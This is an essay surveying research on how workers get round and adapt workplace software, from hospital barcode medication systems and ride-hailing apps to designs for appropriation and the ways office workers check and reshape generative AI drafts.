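Hospitals use barcodes to prevent medication errors. Before giving a drug, the nurse scans the barcodes on the package and the patient's wristband, and the computer gives a warning if the patient, drug or dose does not match the order. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck et al., 2008) examines how nurses used two widely sold systems of this kind at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006.

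Workarounds are hard to find by any single method, because people may not mention them or may no longer notice them, so the researchers combined five methods. They observed and shadowed nurses on their rounds; interviewed nurses, pharmacists and managers; sat in on staff meetings; examined a month of computer logs from four of the hospitals; and took part in one hospital's analysis of how its medication process could fail. That analysis found 202 possible failures, 92 of which involved the barcode system.

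They identified 15 kinds of workaround. In seven of these, staff left out a step, such as scanning the patient. In another, staff recorded a drug before giving it. In the other seven, staff added or changed a step in a way that hospital rules did not allow. The table gives five examples.

| What staff did | Why | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned a copy of the wristband barcode from a doorjamb, cart or belt ring | It saved time and effort at the bedside | Wrong patient |
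| Scanned one package several times | The full dose came in several packages | Wrong drug or dose |
| Left the computer cart in the corridor | It was too big for the room or plugged into the wall | Nobody sees the warning of a wrong patient |
| Recorded a drug as given before the patient took it | The system asked for the record straight after the scan | The patient misses a dose that appears in the record |
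| Muted the alarm | They worried about disturbing patients | Nobody hears the warning of a wrong patient or drug |

Koppel and colleagues listed 31 probable causes of the workarounds, and most had little to do with careless nurses. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, wireless connections dropped, and the pharmacy sent two 20-milligram tablets when the scanner would accept only one 40-milligram tablet. On some packages, a reminder label covered the barcode it told staff to scan. Technological and organisational problems contributed to all 15 kinds of workaround. Too much trust in the system was another cause. Some nurses stopped reading the drug's name because they expected the scanner to catch any mistake.

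If a nurse cannot scan a barcode, or thinks a warning is mistaken, she can override the system by giving a reason and recording the drug anyway. In December 2005 nurses at the four hospitals did this for 10.3 per cent of 307,698 recorded medications, and overrode the patient check in 4.2 per cent of 142,203 cases. The most common reason for a medication override, given 24,620 times, was a failed scan, though the entries did not show whether the barcode or the scanner was at fault. The most common reason for a patient override, given 3,631 times, was a missing or unreadable wristband.

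Koppel and colleagues warn that these figures do not show how often workarounds happened. A nurse who overrides the system because a wristband is soaked leaves a record the hospital can follow up. If she instead scans a spare copy of the patient's barcode on the doorjamb, the log shows a correct scan of the patient. So the logs miss some of the workarounds that most directly defeat the check.

The researchers also did not measure harm to patients, so the study shows which errors the workarounds made possible but not how many they caused. The evidence that the system prevented errors is better. In the year to May 2007, nurses at the four hospitals changed what they were about to do after 23,828 warnings of a mismatched drug or patient, nearly four for every thousand scans. Some of those mismatches may have been harmless, but a nurse who bypasses the scan loses this protection.

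A study of five nursing homes, which Alter quotes, describes a more deliberate way round a safety check. The ordering software blocked excessive doses, so staff entered several smaller doses of the same drug to reach the amount the doctor had ordered. The block was meant to prompt staff to discuss the dose with the doctor or a pharmacist, but they were most often seen splitting it instead.

Barcode workarounds have outlasted the systems that Koppel and colleagues examined. Outpatient Surgery's *Ideas That Work* (2024) reports that the patient safety organisation ECRI listed them among its ten main concerns for 2024 and warned that they could be deadly. Research on electronic health records points to the same mixture of causes. According to *A chronology of definitions*, Blijleven and colleagues first concluded that workarounds come from people, tasks and organisations as well as from software,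 and later reviewed 62 studies published between 2010 and 2021. They distinguish avoidable workarounds from unavoidable ones, and isolated workarounds from those that set off others. The doorjamb barcode is mostly avoidable, whereas a nurse with a dead scanner and a patient in pain has fewer choices.

### When software does the managing

In one call centre that Alter describes, the customer management system told agents what to do next, whereas print workers and nurses only had to report to their software. The system showed agents screens and scripts that often did not suit the caller, and would not let them continue until they had filled in the expected answers. The agents typed whatever would get them through, which they called "lying to the computer". Russell, who studied the centre, saw this less as resistance to management than as a way of serving customers in spite of the software.

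In two workplaces, the people who were supposed to enforce a system helped staff get round it. Social workers at a child welfare service had seven days to complete an initial assessment, which was often too short for a complicated case. The service invented a category, "Review Initial Assessment", so that staff could keep working after the deadline without appearing to miss it. At a company, junior managers helped sales staff decide whether to enter a sale in the current quarter or the next, so that everyone looked good to senior managers.

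Such tactics sometimes benefit mainly the people who use them. When American hospitals moved from payment for each service to payment by diagnosis, the share of stroke patients in two New England states given the more severe and better-paid diagnosis rose from 28 to 72 per cent. Some of the rise may reflect more precise diagnosis, but strokes probably did not become that much more severe. Alter counts this as a workaround too, because his definition includes dishonest workarounds as well as honest ones.

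Organisations often respond by tightening the rules, which can make the records worse. In one study that Alter cites, a quality control group insisted that other units complete detailed project plans. Staff who did not yet know the answers filled in the forms with invalid data to gain time. The study's author concluded that the tighter the control, the more false data it might produce.

Ride-hailing and delivery drivers depend on such software more than most employees. An app offers them jobs, sets their pay and scores them, usually by an undisclosed formula, so they learn the rules by trial and error and by comparing notes with other drivers. A driver may find that turning down low-paying trips brings better offers, or that it lowers a score that determines who gets offers. Many run two competing apps and take whichever job pays more.

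Drivers can also try to raise the fare together. Suppose there are 40 drivers outside a station and 30 passengers asking for a ride. If 20 drivers log off at once, the app detects ten fewer drivers than passengers and raises the fare. The 20 then log back on to collect it. The plan works only while they all stay logged off, because a driver who logs on early gets the higher fare and lowers it for everyone else. Passengers pay more, and some may miss a train.

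The platform can respond in ways that the Department and the printing company could not. It owns the software and tracks every driver's movements, so it can change the formula overnight, ignore sudden drops in the number of drivers, hide a trip's destination until the driver accepts it, or suspend accounts. Drivers may lose a tactic once the platform notices it, so they have good reason to keep quiet about what they know, including real faults in the software.

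In *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, Qin and Cheon (2026) argue that researchers on human-computer interaction should make more use of labour process theory, which analyses how employers turn the time they pay for into work. They trace the theory from Marx through Harry Braverman to Michael Burawoy. Braverman argued that managers use technology to take the planning of work away from the people who do it. On that view, workarounds let workers take some of it back. Burawoy, who worked in a machine shop, noticed that operators made a game of beating their piece rates, and that playing it led them to accept the rules. Drivers who work out how the app scores them may be in a similar position. They earn somewhat more and the platform keeps its drivers, but the platform still sets the rate and the rules.

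### Do workarounds help or harm?

In *When is a workaround*, a study of users who tailored a new system and introduced it in administrative departments, Pollock (2005) questions whether "workaround" describes an action in itself. Whether an action counts as a workaround depends on who is asked. At the London print shop, "labour charge" was a function that PF2's makers had supplied. The operators saw it as a way past a restriction, while a manager who wanted a live view of the shop floor could have called it a failure to use the system properly. Koppel and colleagues had a related problem when counting workarounds. They checked hospital policies first, and they suspect that they missed some workarounds because hospitals had already adopted them as good practice.

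Alter describes a hotel chain whose head office restricted staff internet use so tightly that marketing and sales managers could not reach their customers. One marketing manager paid for a private connection himself, with the quiet support of his immediate boss and the hotel's general manager, who thought he was doing his job even though head office saw it as a breach of policy. Managers now disagree in much the same way about employees who use AI tools without approval.

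So counting workarounds is little help in judging whether they do good. We learn more by asking who bears the risk and whether anyone who could repair the fault finds out about it. The clerk who types zeros leaves the risk with the tenant and the maintenance office. A nurse who scans the doorjamb puts the patient at risk, and a driver who logs off to raise the fare makes passengers pay more. London's operators bore much of the burden themselves by working overtime. Workarounds can also hurt the people who use them. *A chronology of definitions* summarises Halbesleben's finding that they contribute to injuries among health care workers.

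Workarounds kept work going in every case here, but they revealed design faults only to people who examined them. Koppel and colleagues did, and the hospitals and software vendors then made changes that reduced several of the workarounds. Nobody at the Department seems to have examined the print shop's records in that way, and the London staff went on working overtime. An organisation that reads only its own reports is likely to conclude that the system is working well, because the workaround has supplied the data the system requires.

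Punishing workarounds discourages workers from reporting faults, because a worker who explains how she gets round a fault is also admitting she broke the rules. Koppel and colleagues found no malice behind any of the workarounds they identified. They recommend coaching staff and making the official procedure easier than the workaround, and they think repeating the rules or adding more may not reduce workarounds. *Why Managers Tolerate Workarounds* (2014), a study of two organisations, examines when managers let workarounds pass for the sake of better performance. Tolerating a workaround keeps the work moving, but if the manager says nothing about it, the fault remains for the next shift.

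Organisations should sometimes forbid a workaround even when it addresses a real problem. Alter describes a telephone switching station whose staff had disabled battery alarms because of earlier false alarms. When the power failed, this and other errors turned a manageable fault into one that grounded flights for 85,000 passengers. The false alarms were a real defect, but disabling the alarms also removed the only warning of a rarer and much more serious fault.

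*Digital workarounds* (University of Groningen, 2026) asks in its title whether people should comply with the technology or with the organisation's policy. On a hospital ward, a nurse can do one without the other. A nurse who gives an urgently needed drug without scanning it, after checking the patient's name and the dose herself, breaks the procedure but fulfils its purpose. A colleague who scans a copy of the patient's barcode on the doorjamb satisfies the software without checking who is in the bed. The log will contain an override from the first nurse but nothing unusual from the second.

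## Designing for uses nobody foresaw

The keypads at the print shop and the scanners on the wards caused trouble partly because they left no room for work their designers had not foreseen. In *Designing for Appropriation*, Dix (2007) accepts that nobody can design for the unexpected, but argues that designers can still allow it by making things that people can finish for themselves when the need arises.

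Dix argues that designers must have some influence over how easy appropriation is, because a design can make it almost impossible. An espresso machine, for example, is so specialised that it is hard to think of another use for it. He would not change the espresso machine, though, because it does its one job very well.

According to Dourish, a technology can be flexible in two ways. Flexibility through control lets people adjust settings or reprogram the system, as Buttons did. Flexibility through openness means that the system is not tied to a particular use, just as email suits any style of conversation.

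Portholes, a system he helped to build at Xerox, was open in this sense. It regularly sent snapshots of offices in Palo Alto and Cambridge to colleagues' screens so that the two groups could see who was around. One December morning, the Cambridge staff found Christmas greetings in the pictures. The Californians had set up displays in front of their cameras, most with cut-out images of themselves. Portholes had no greeting function, but it didn't need one because it transmitted whatever was in front of the camera.

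### Dix's seven guidelines

Dix needed material for his students and a textbook revision, but he found much more research on why appropriation matters than advice on how to design for it. He drew seven guidelines from that research and his own experience. He wanted them to make designers think and warned against using them as a checklist.

| Guideline | What the designer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
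| Allow interpretation | Leaves some elements without a fixed meaning | Mac users can colour a file red and decide what red means |
| Provide visibility | Lets people see how the system works | Signal bars help phone users find a spot with better reception |
| Expose intentions | Makes clear what a rule is for | Staff who know why they log in can judge whether sharing a login does harm |
| Support, not control | Provides the functions for a task without dictating the steps | A program offers a step-by-step guide for common cases but keeps the separate functions available |
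| Plugability and configuration | Lets people connect parts in new ways | A Mac user chains together actions that tint photographs and email them to friends |
| Encourage sharing | Makes it easy to pass on tricks | A "tips" button lets users attach advice to a function |
| Learn from appropriation | Watches what people do and redesigns the product | A manufacturer sees people opening paint tins with old screwdrivers and makes a tin opener |

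Exposing intentions is the riskiest of these for a designer, because people who know the reason for a rule can also see when the rule is pointless. Dix imagines a work group whose system is slow to log into, so one member logs in each morning and everyone uses that session. This may be fine if the login is for security and nobody leaves the machine unattended, but it defeats the purpose if the login loads each person's own settings. A designer who has to state the purpose may notice a better solution, such as one secure login followed by a quick way to switch between users.

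Dix thinks this guideline matters most in safety-critical systems, where people often need to follow the design exactly. He expects them to bypass controls they do not understand, and gives Chernobyl as an example. The barcode workarounds only partly support this, because the nurses who scanned a copied barcode on the doorjamb probably knew what the scan was for.

His two case studies concern small changes to software. OnCue, a desktop tool from the dot-com years, examined any text a user copied and offered services that might suit it, such as a telephone search for a name. One enthusiastic user often wanted to look up something that was not in any document, so he would open an empty document, type the name, and copy it to make onCue react. The designers had never thought of this. In the next release, they added a small box to type in, which opened when the user clicked the onCue icon.

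In the other case, the person who managed book orders for an online shop asked for a way to mark an order as incomplete, partly so that the finance staff would notice it. Dix and his colleagues gave her a choice of icons, such as stars and a question mark, and a field for notes, without saying what any icon meant. At first she used them only to mark incomplete orders. Later, orders waiting for an out-of-stock book had their own icon and the book's title in the notes, so the order list doubled as a list of books to reorder. An "incomplete" flag would not have allowed this.

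Dix chose these cases to illustrate his own guidelines, and he admits that such principles are hard to validate. He also had to infer the bookseller's system from the orders, because the staff had changed and he could not ask.

### Documents without folders

The shop's notes field made one part of an otherwise ordinary system open to appropriation. At Xerox PARC, a team that included Dourish tried to make a whole document system open in this way. *Extending Document Management Systems with User-Specific Active Properties* (Dourish, Edwards and colleagues, 2000) describes the result, Placeless Documents.

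The team wanted to overcome the limits of folders. A document about travel plans may matter for both the budget and the schedule, but it can sit in only one folder. People have to choose that folder before they know what they will need the document for, and reorganising a large collection later is tedious. Backups and remote access are also organised by folder, so the technical staff's needs limit how everyone else can arrange their documents.

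Placeless replaced folders with properties. Each property has a name and a value, such as "topic = budget" or "status = draft", and a document can have any number of them. A file path such as "Papers/In progress/Placeless" contains the same kind of information, but in a fixed order. With properties, a user can ask for everything in progress, or everything about Placeless, and can add a new property at any time without moving the document.

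Some properties, which the team called *active properties*, also contained a program that ran when someone did something to the document. A "backup" property copied the document to tape, a "summarise" property wrote a new summary whenever the text changed, and a "logged" property recorded everyone who opened the document. Users could attach several active properties to one document, and the properties kept working when no application was open.

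Placeless also distinguished *universal* properties, which everyone could see, from *personal* ones. In Dourish's example, a purchase order is a new computer to the employee, a budget item to the manager, and an installation job to the technical staff. Each can label the document accordingly without affecting the others. Dourish, Edwards and colleagues (1999) had built an earlier prototype, *Presto*, in which readers could mark a colleague's paper as "interesting" without everybody else seeing the mark.

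The documents stayed where they were, on the web, a mail server or a disk. Placeless appeared to ordinary programs such as Word as another network drive, so people could adopt it without giving up the software they already used.

Active properties let people adapt documents, but they could also stop later users from doing so. The team wrote one called Immutable for documents such as signed purchase authorisations, where nobody should change the text above the manager's signature. It blocked both changes to the text and its own removal, so the text was fixed permanently.

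### Macadam: four layers and one letter

The team applied Placeless to the filing problems of the bridge engineers. Dourish, Lamping and Rodden (1999), in *Building Bridges*, observed that people collaborate on the categories for a collection of documents as well as on the documents. According to Dourish (2000), in *Technical and Social Features of Categorisation Schemes*, the engineers needed software that let their categories change gradually, gave people with different relationships to a project different views of the files, and linked these views so that the files still made sense to everyone.

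The prototype, Macadam, treated the filing scheme as a stack of translucent sheets. The bottom sheet was the organisation's official scheme. The three sheets above it were for the project, the work group and the individual, in that order, and each recorded only its changes to the sheets beneath.

Suppose a resident writes to the engineers that her cellar flooded last winter. The official scheme has a category called Floodplain Evaluations. The project has renamed it River Flooding, the work group has added a subcategory for letters from residents, and the engineer who receives the letter has added her own subcategory for letters she still has to answer. The engineer files the letter there, and Macadam records which layers were in force at the time. Other people can then view the collection with as many layers as they find useful.

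| Layers switched on | Who might use this view | Where the letter appears |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Someone in another building years later | Floodplain Evaluations |
| Official, project | An engineer in another group on the project | River Flooding |
| Official, project, group | A colleague in the same group | River Flooding, Letters from residents |
| All four | The engineer who filed it | River Flooding, Letters from residents, To answer |

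Macadam stores each group's changes to the official scheme, so the software can undo them for anyone who does not share them. If each group had instead edited its own copy, somebody would later have had to work out how the categories in different copies corresponded.

The example is easy because every new category sits inside an official one. If the group had created a category with no official parent, the letter would have no obvious place in the official view, and somebody would still have to decide where to put it.

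Macadam would also have been less help with the engineer who settled for Drainage, because it can translate only the departures that people make by changing the scheme. The engineer left the scheme as it was, so Macadam would have had nothing to undo, and the document would appear under Drainage in every view. Placeless did make such a choice less necessary by allowing a document to have several categories at once.

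### Bernoulli: a form that knows its next step

Macadam used properties only as labels, but the team also built Bernoulli, a workflow system that used active properties. Workflow systems pass a document from one stage of a process to the next, and usually require people to do their part inside a special application. Bernoulli instead attached two active properties to the document. One examined what people wrote in the document and, when someone filled in the fields of a form, moved the form to the next stage, so people could use any editor they liked. The other supplied information to a separate tool that drew a diagram of the process and showed the document's progress.

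Bernoulli was also meant to help with the problem at the building society, where staff went from desk to desk to find out who had supplied a salary figure. At each stage of a loan application, it could store links to the documents, people or other sources behind the information, and these links stayed with the application. A colleague who later assessed the loan could then look up where the figure had come from instead of asking around. But someone earlier in the process might have to record the source and, like the inspectors with the shared calendar, would gain nothing from doing so.

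### Three principles and the trouble with each

Dourish drew three design principles from this work, but the systems he had built also gave him reasons to doubt that any of them would be easy to follow.

He argues that a system should support several perspectives on the same information, which means storing the information separately from the categories that describe it. Properties worked well for storage but often made a poor interface. The team's email program therefore stored the state of each message as properties but displayed them as folders, flags and fonts. Folders may still be a good way to show documents, even if they are a bad way to store them. *Planz to put our digital information in its place* (2010) later took the opposite approach, presenting a prototype built on the idea that a stronger sense of place would solve many filing problems.

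People also need to see what their actions will do, or they cannot make a system work for them. Active properties made this harder. Saving a purchase order might back it up, add a line to a log and alert a manager, because three different people had attached code to it. Designers could not explain this combination in a manual because none of them had chosen it. Dourish concluded that the components must be open to inspection, so that an account of what the system is doing can be put together as it runs, but the hard part, meeting this requirement, remained to be done.

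Finally, he argues that applications, rather than the underlying platform, should control how people share information. Placeless had a built-in division between personal and universal properties. When the team built applications for particular groups, they found that sharing depended on the task and on how each group chose to work. Macadam alone needed two levels between one person and everyone, the project and the group.

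Placeless was in daily use for about two years and handled collections of tens of thousands of documents. Its developers were its main users, and about ten people relied on it for their email for some time. Other research groups built software on it. Dourish says he is not trying to evaluate the technology, and in his account of Macadam he reports no results from engineers filing with it. Developers can read the code when their system surprises them, so we can learn little from their experience about how office staff would have coped with active properties.

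### Seeds that grow and need replanting

Dourish's principles concern what a system should be like when people start to use it, while Gerhard Fischer and his colleagues at the University of Colorado were more concerned with how to maintain a system that users keep changing for years. Giaccardi and Fischer (2008), in *Creativity and Evolution*, advocate what they call metadesign, in which designers treat whatever emerges during use as an opportunity instead of trying to eliminate it.

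Fischer's group gave the game SimCity as an example of a closed system. Players can reduce crime only by building more police stations, because the designers provided no other remedy, such as spending more on social services. The group concluded that this made the game unsuitable for real planning, and built a planning tool whose users could add new objects and change how existing ones behaved.

Fischer and Ostwald (2002), in *Seeding, Evolutionary Growth, and Reseeding*, divide the life of such a system into repeating phases. In *seeding*, developers and future users assemble a first collection of information and tools, which can be incomplete because gaps may even prompt people to add to it. During *evolutionary growth*, users extend the seed while doing their own work, without the developers. They are solving immediate problems, so their additions may not fit together well. When the collection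 becomes hard to use, developers and users reorganise it in a *reseeding* phase, which starts the next round of growth. Open-source software follows a similar course when a new major version properly incorporates years of patches.

Fischer and Ostwald tried the model on university courses. Each year's students were meant to build on what earlier students had added to a shared website, DynaSites. In spring 2000, a course on the information society produced 362 entries. Many of the answers to reading assignments contained interesting ideas, but almost all had the default title, such as "Re: Assignment 7", and a single discussion could contain up to 25 entries with the same name. Students rarely linked related entries, and they typed book references into their answers instead of adding them to the shared list, where the software could have found them. Only people who had taken the course could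 make sense of the site.

The growth phase had therefore worked, and it left a great deal to reorganise. The researchers had not yet involved students in this because a semester was barely long enough for them to get used to the approach. They also saw that reorganising other people's contributions can be unfair to their authors and can destroy the context that gave the contributions meaning. They suggested adding new structures, such as an annotated index, and leaving the original entries as they were.

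Students are an imperfect test of the model because they leave at the end of term and gain little from a tidy archive. But the housing clerk would also gain little from clearly naming files that only her successor will need. The model depends on somebody doing the reseeding, and the Colorado trial mainly shows how much reseeding would be needed.

### A feedback button inside the program

Upgrades like the one at Athena can also break something that a whole department depends on. In *Understanding and Designing Appropriation Infrastructures*, Stevens describes a company whose central IT department upgraded every copy of Excel at once. The upgrade broke an application that one department had built and could not do without, because the application used a macro function that the new version no longer supported.

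Stevens, working with Pipek and Volker Wulf, wanted to bring users and developers closer together. Pipek's use discourse environment had let users discuss a tool inside the tool. An *appropriation infrastructure* would also let them adapt the tool and would send their problems and ideas to its developers. Stevens tested parts of this idea in BSCWeasel, a desktop program for a shared online workspace called BSCW.

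BSCWeasel had a help system, CHiC, which users could discuss and add to, and a feedback tool called PaDU, short for Participatory Design in Use. PaDU always showed two buttons on the toolbar, one for reporting a problem and one for proposing an idea. Pressing either took a screenshot, which the user could draw on and annotate. The report went into the developers' public list of requests, where the user could follow its progress and add comments.

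The first version asked a series of questions drawn from research on usability testing, and users found the questions and their order confusing. Stevens replaced them with one question about what had attracted the user's attention. Users also wanted to think an idea over before making it public, so he added a way to save private drafts.

From 2005, BSCWeasel was available to about 30 researchers at a university and a research institute 100 kilometres away, and about ten used it regularly. Roughly half of the users tried PaDU. Between September 2005 and July 2007 they sent 130 requests, and the developers carried out about half. Some of the resulting functions, such as downloading several files at once, were the ones their proposers valued most.

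Users and developers rarely had the discussions Stevens had hoped for. Developers sometimes asked what a request meant, but most requests only led them to talk among themselves. Most of the ideas were small improvements, such as showing the size of an upload before it starts. Stevens sees the tool as a supplement to workshops in which users and developers think more broadly about the work.

CHiC, meanwhile, served mainly as an ordinary help system. Users did not always know which of the two channels to use, because that depended on whether they had found a fault or made a mistake. One user who could not connect to the server did not know whether the cause was a fault or a mistake. Another sent a question through PaDU and then withdrew it because she thought she might just not know enough about the program. Stevens concluded that the channels should not have been separate. People who are stuck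 often cannot tell what kind of problem they have, and software that makes them choose between channels may discourage them from asking.

The 50 per cent success rate owes a lot to the group's small size, as Stevens acknowledges. At the same number of requests per user, a product with 10,000 regular users would have received 130,000 requests in those two years. Larger ideas can still be adopted. A user of Eclipse, an open-source platform for programming tools, suggested on its public list of faults and requests that people should be able to build ordinary desktop programs on it. The suggestion drew 52 comments, and the resulting feature, which BSCWeasel itself ran on, became one of the main innovations of the next major version.

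### Objections to leaving room

Some kinds of flexibility complicate a system more than others. In Placeless, an active property could at first calculate its value when someone read it, so a search for every document marked "important" had to run code for each one whose mark might have changed. The team dropped this feature because it was only occasionally useful but always added overhead. The bookshop's notes field needed no such machinery because the software did nothing with what people wrote there, which also meant that writing a note could not order a book. Leaving a system open is usually less work for the developer than controlling how people use it, but it leaves more for users to do themselves.

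Dix accepts this trade-off. Closed designs often seem more sophisticated because they do more for people, and he thinks a design that leads users through each step may be right for very repetitive work. The objection is therefore strongest where a task hardly varies. But designers have wrongly assumed that a task doesn't vary before, as with PF2's model of one operator printing one job.

Outsiders find local changes hard to follow, and open designs handle this worse than controlled ones. Macadam could show outsiders the official categories because it had a record of every change. The bookshop had no record of what a star or a question mark meant. After the staff changed, a newcomer would have had to guess from the orders, as Dix did. A line of explanation beside the icons would help, but users may not write one, since the students in Colorado would not even change a title.

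Most people will make little use of the freedom designers give them to adapt a system. Few of the staff at Project Athena had tailored their whole environment, and Dix expects only a small subset of users to write scripts, however easy it becomes. He suggests making it simple for those few to share what they make. Fischer and Ostwald also want to encourage such people, but they found that technology alone would not produce participation. It also takes a culture in which contributing counts as part of the work, as it did for the gardeners in the CAD companies. Openness may reach many people who would never use a settings menu, since writing a note takes no technical skill.

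When makers learn from appropriation, they may profit from ideas that users supplied for free. Dix describes an entrepreneur who notices which screwdrivers make good paint-tin openers and designs a special tool, and he calls this a form of co-design. The users who had the idea might disagree if they had to pay for the new tool. The onCue user lost a trick he was proud of, but he at least got a better program.

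Stevens found that several users ignored the feedback forms in commercial products because they never learned what became of their comments. PaDU let users follow a request and join the discussion, but the developers still made the decisions. Eclipse's managers went further and promised an open discussion with the community before they approved any change that would break existing software. Many Eclipse users were programmers who could follow a technical argument about such a change. The housing clerk's macros might be just as much at risk, but she would need somebody to explain what the change meant for her letters.

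## How workers make generative AI fit their work

The housing clerk's word processor had a fixed list of functions, and with enough patience she could have found them all in the menus. Generative AI produces text, code, images or other content in response to instructions in ordinary language, but a chatbot shows her little more than an empty text box. Nothing on the screen indicates that it can draft a letter to a tenant, repair a spreadsheet formula or turn rough notes into minutes, so she has to think of each use herself or hear about it from someone.

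Generative AI makes tailoring much easier, because a worker can ask in a sentence for changes that used to take a macro or a programming language. It has almost removed the steep rise in skill that more advanced tailoring required, which the Buttons system was designed to make more gradual.

But she has more checking to do. A macro can go wrong unnoticed, but it does the same thing every Friday, so she can test it on a few letters and then mostly leave it alone. A chatbot may word the same letter differently each time, and a wrong notice period reads as smoothly as a correct one. Suppose one letter in fifty contains a serious mistake. If she sends forty on a Friday, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 55 per cent (1 − 0.98⁴⁰), and testing last week's letters will not help her find it. She has to check each letter against the rent records and the rules, which she can do only if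 she knows the rules.

People who are at ease with computers quickly find new uses for generative AI. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, report an anonymous survey at JetBrains, a company that makes software development tools. Staff in technical roles evaluated two coding agents, AI systems that write and change software over several steps on their own. In 63 per cent of 167 evaluations, the respondent had used the agent for coding in the past week, and in 89 per cent they had used it for something else, most often analysing data, brainstorming or research.

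### Making a draft safe to send

Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026), in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, interviewed 27 workers at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, including a law firm, a fashion designer and a hiking company. All the workers used generative AI at least three times a week, and most dealt directly with clients. The paper appeared in October 2026, but the interviews took place between July and October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, when the tools were much weaker than today's. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, warn against reading the interviews as an assessment of current systems.

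Abdulhamid and colleagues describe five practices, which often overlapped. Workers had the AI write a first draft, steered it with further instructions and edits, compared several tools, made the result defensible before a client saw it, and fixed whatever did not fit local conditions.

Generative AI produced drafts quickly, and a financial consultant said that jobs that used to take two hours now took thirty or forty minutes. A lawyer asked for polite ways to remind a client who was four months behind with his fees. It took some learning to word requests well, and one trainer asked ChatGPT for help with this. The financial consultant gave the same instructions to three tools and compared the answers. Someone still had to choose between answers that differed, and matching answers could still be wrong because similar tools may make the same mistakes.

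Abdulhamid and colleagues call the fourth practice *release work*, the effort of making a document defensible before it leaves the business. At the law firm, a partner told staff to treat AI output only as a starting point and go back to the statutes, and a librarian checked with the government printers whether Parliament had changed the law. A sales lead found that the links ChatGPT had given as sources were dead. The answer seemed right, but the lead had to research it again to find references that would stand up to a client's questions. Release work also includes deciding what not to hand over to AI. A manager at a printing firm let AI help with analysis but would "never allow it to make financial decisions".

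CSCW researchers already used the term "articulation work" for the effort of fitting several people's tasks together. Abdulhamid and colleagues separate release work from it because one person can do release work alone, and does it because an outsider may ask questions. Managers already checked letters drafted by assistants before signing them, but they could ask the assistant where a figure came from, just as the building society's staff could walk to a colleague's desk to ask about a salary. A worker checking a chatbot's draft may have to work out the source without anyone to ask.

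Release work also depends on knowing the subject. One participant used AI to contribute to a joint proposal in a field where they had "no deep experience or understanding", and thought the contribution went well beyond those of people who knew the field. The researchers could not tell from an interview whether the proposal was good or only well phrased. Another participant, who trained staff in the power sector, advised people to use AI only within their own expertise because otherwise "you cannot review it, you cannot check".

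More recent evidence suggests that many workers change very little of what AI produces. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults, asked about ten common work tasks. Respondents used 66 per cent of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and substantially reworked or redid only 5 per cent. This doesn't contradict the interviews. A worker can spend half an hour checking a contract and change nothing, and much office work never reaches a client. The tools have also improved since 2023. But the survey measured edits, so the 66 per cent could equally include work by people who had stopped checking. Light editing didn't always make a job faster either. Respondents reported saving time on 37 per cent of tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53 per cent where it did most or all of it.

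### Output that does not fit

Some drafts in the Kenyan and Nigerian businesses were fluent but didn't fit the local context. Abdulhamid and colleagues call this *context misfit*, and they found it in how the tools handled local institutions and language and in how they portrayed people. The Kenyan law partner said that even tools connected to the internet gave "Americanised" answers. For example, they missed a court decision that changed how lawyers read a statute, which was available only as a scan. A colleague asked for the creation story of the Meru people and got a different one each time they objected to the answer.

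The head of the hiking company asked for a picture of a Black hiker and got one with what looked like a white man's hair. A landscape photograph of Kenya came back with snow. Voice software could pronounce London and Everest but not the local names, and another founder's cloned voice had a British or American accent.

People fixed what they could by rewriting drafts in their own voice, naming the exact mountain instead of asking for a hike, adding local sources or trying another tool. The hiking company paid for the voice software for a month, then gave it up because training it on local speech was taking too long. The researchers interviewed in English, so they probably missed some of the problems people had in other languages.

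Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026) heard a related complaint when they interviewed 15 professionals in the United States and Canada for *Context Collapse*, including a physician, an accountant and an animator. They also watched most of them use the tools. Several of the researchers worked at the chipmaker Intel. They argue that "context" means different things to the people who build AI and the people who use it. Developers treat it as data to add to a request, such as files, earlier conversations and company documents. For a worker, it also includes which client the job is for, who will read the result and what has changed since last week, and much of this is not in any file.

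Moss and colleagues identify two problems with stored context. In *context rot*, information stays in the system after it stops being useful. A biologist once told ChatGPT that a technique suited a particular experiment. Whenever the biologist later asked for new ideas, ChatGPT recommended the same technique, apparently because of that remark. In *context collapse*, material from separate parts of someone's work gets mixed. A lawyer with two similar clients, for instance, needs to keep what she knows about one out of the other's documents.

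The evidence for context collapse is weaker than the argument for it. In the main example, a radiologist got suggestions about children's diseases for a middle-aged man. The radiologist usually fixed this by telling the system the patient's age and sex, so the system had been missing information rather than mixing up two patients. More data would have helped, as developers assume. The biologist's case fits the argument better, because the problem came from data the system already had.

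Users mostly managed context themselves. They kept a separate conversation for each project or client and used different tools for different purposes. The physician told the tool who the reader was, asking for plain language in instructions to patients and technical language in summaries for other doctors. A research analyst who needed two or three sentences for a newsletter asked for eight and cut them down. Some kept to jobs with many acceptable answers, such as brainstorming, where a poor fit does little harm. The housing clerk might likewise open a new conversation for each tenant, so that one tenant's debt does not turn up in another's letter.

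Moss and colleagues suggest that developers give stored information an expiry date, or have the system prompt users to confirm that old facts still hold. This would move some of the work from the user to the software. Although the study's subtitle concerns barriers to adoption, the researchers chose participants who already used AI often, so the study cannot show how far missing context keeps people from adopting AI.

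### Learning from colleagues and hiding from them

Some of the people in Kenya and Nigeria also edited drafts so nobody could tell AI had written them. One said they added enough personal wording to make it "difficult, if not impossible for people to know". In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) examine how this affects learning. In December 2024 and January 2025, they interviewed 19 people, including a trainee solicitor, an accountant and several software developers. All used generative AI for work at least once a week, and none worked for an organisation that banned it.

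The participants valued hearing how other people used AI. A software engineer preferred to experiment alone but knew that he then learned only "the bits that you find interesting". In his team's weekly meeting, a colleague mentioned using an AI assistant to write unit tests, short programs that check whether a piece of code works. The engineer had not thought of this, and he tried it. A copywriter said a group found a tool's limits faster because members could tell one another what had failed. Xia and colleagues think people may miss uses because they expect AI tools to have the narrow purposes of earlier software.

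But the participants also tried to remove signs of AI from their work. They looked for bland phrasing, too many comments in a program, or words such as "delve". A university lecturer edited his own writing using guidelines for spotting AI in students' essays.

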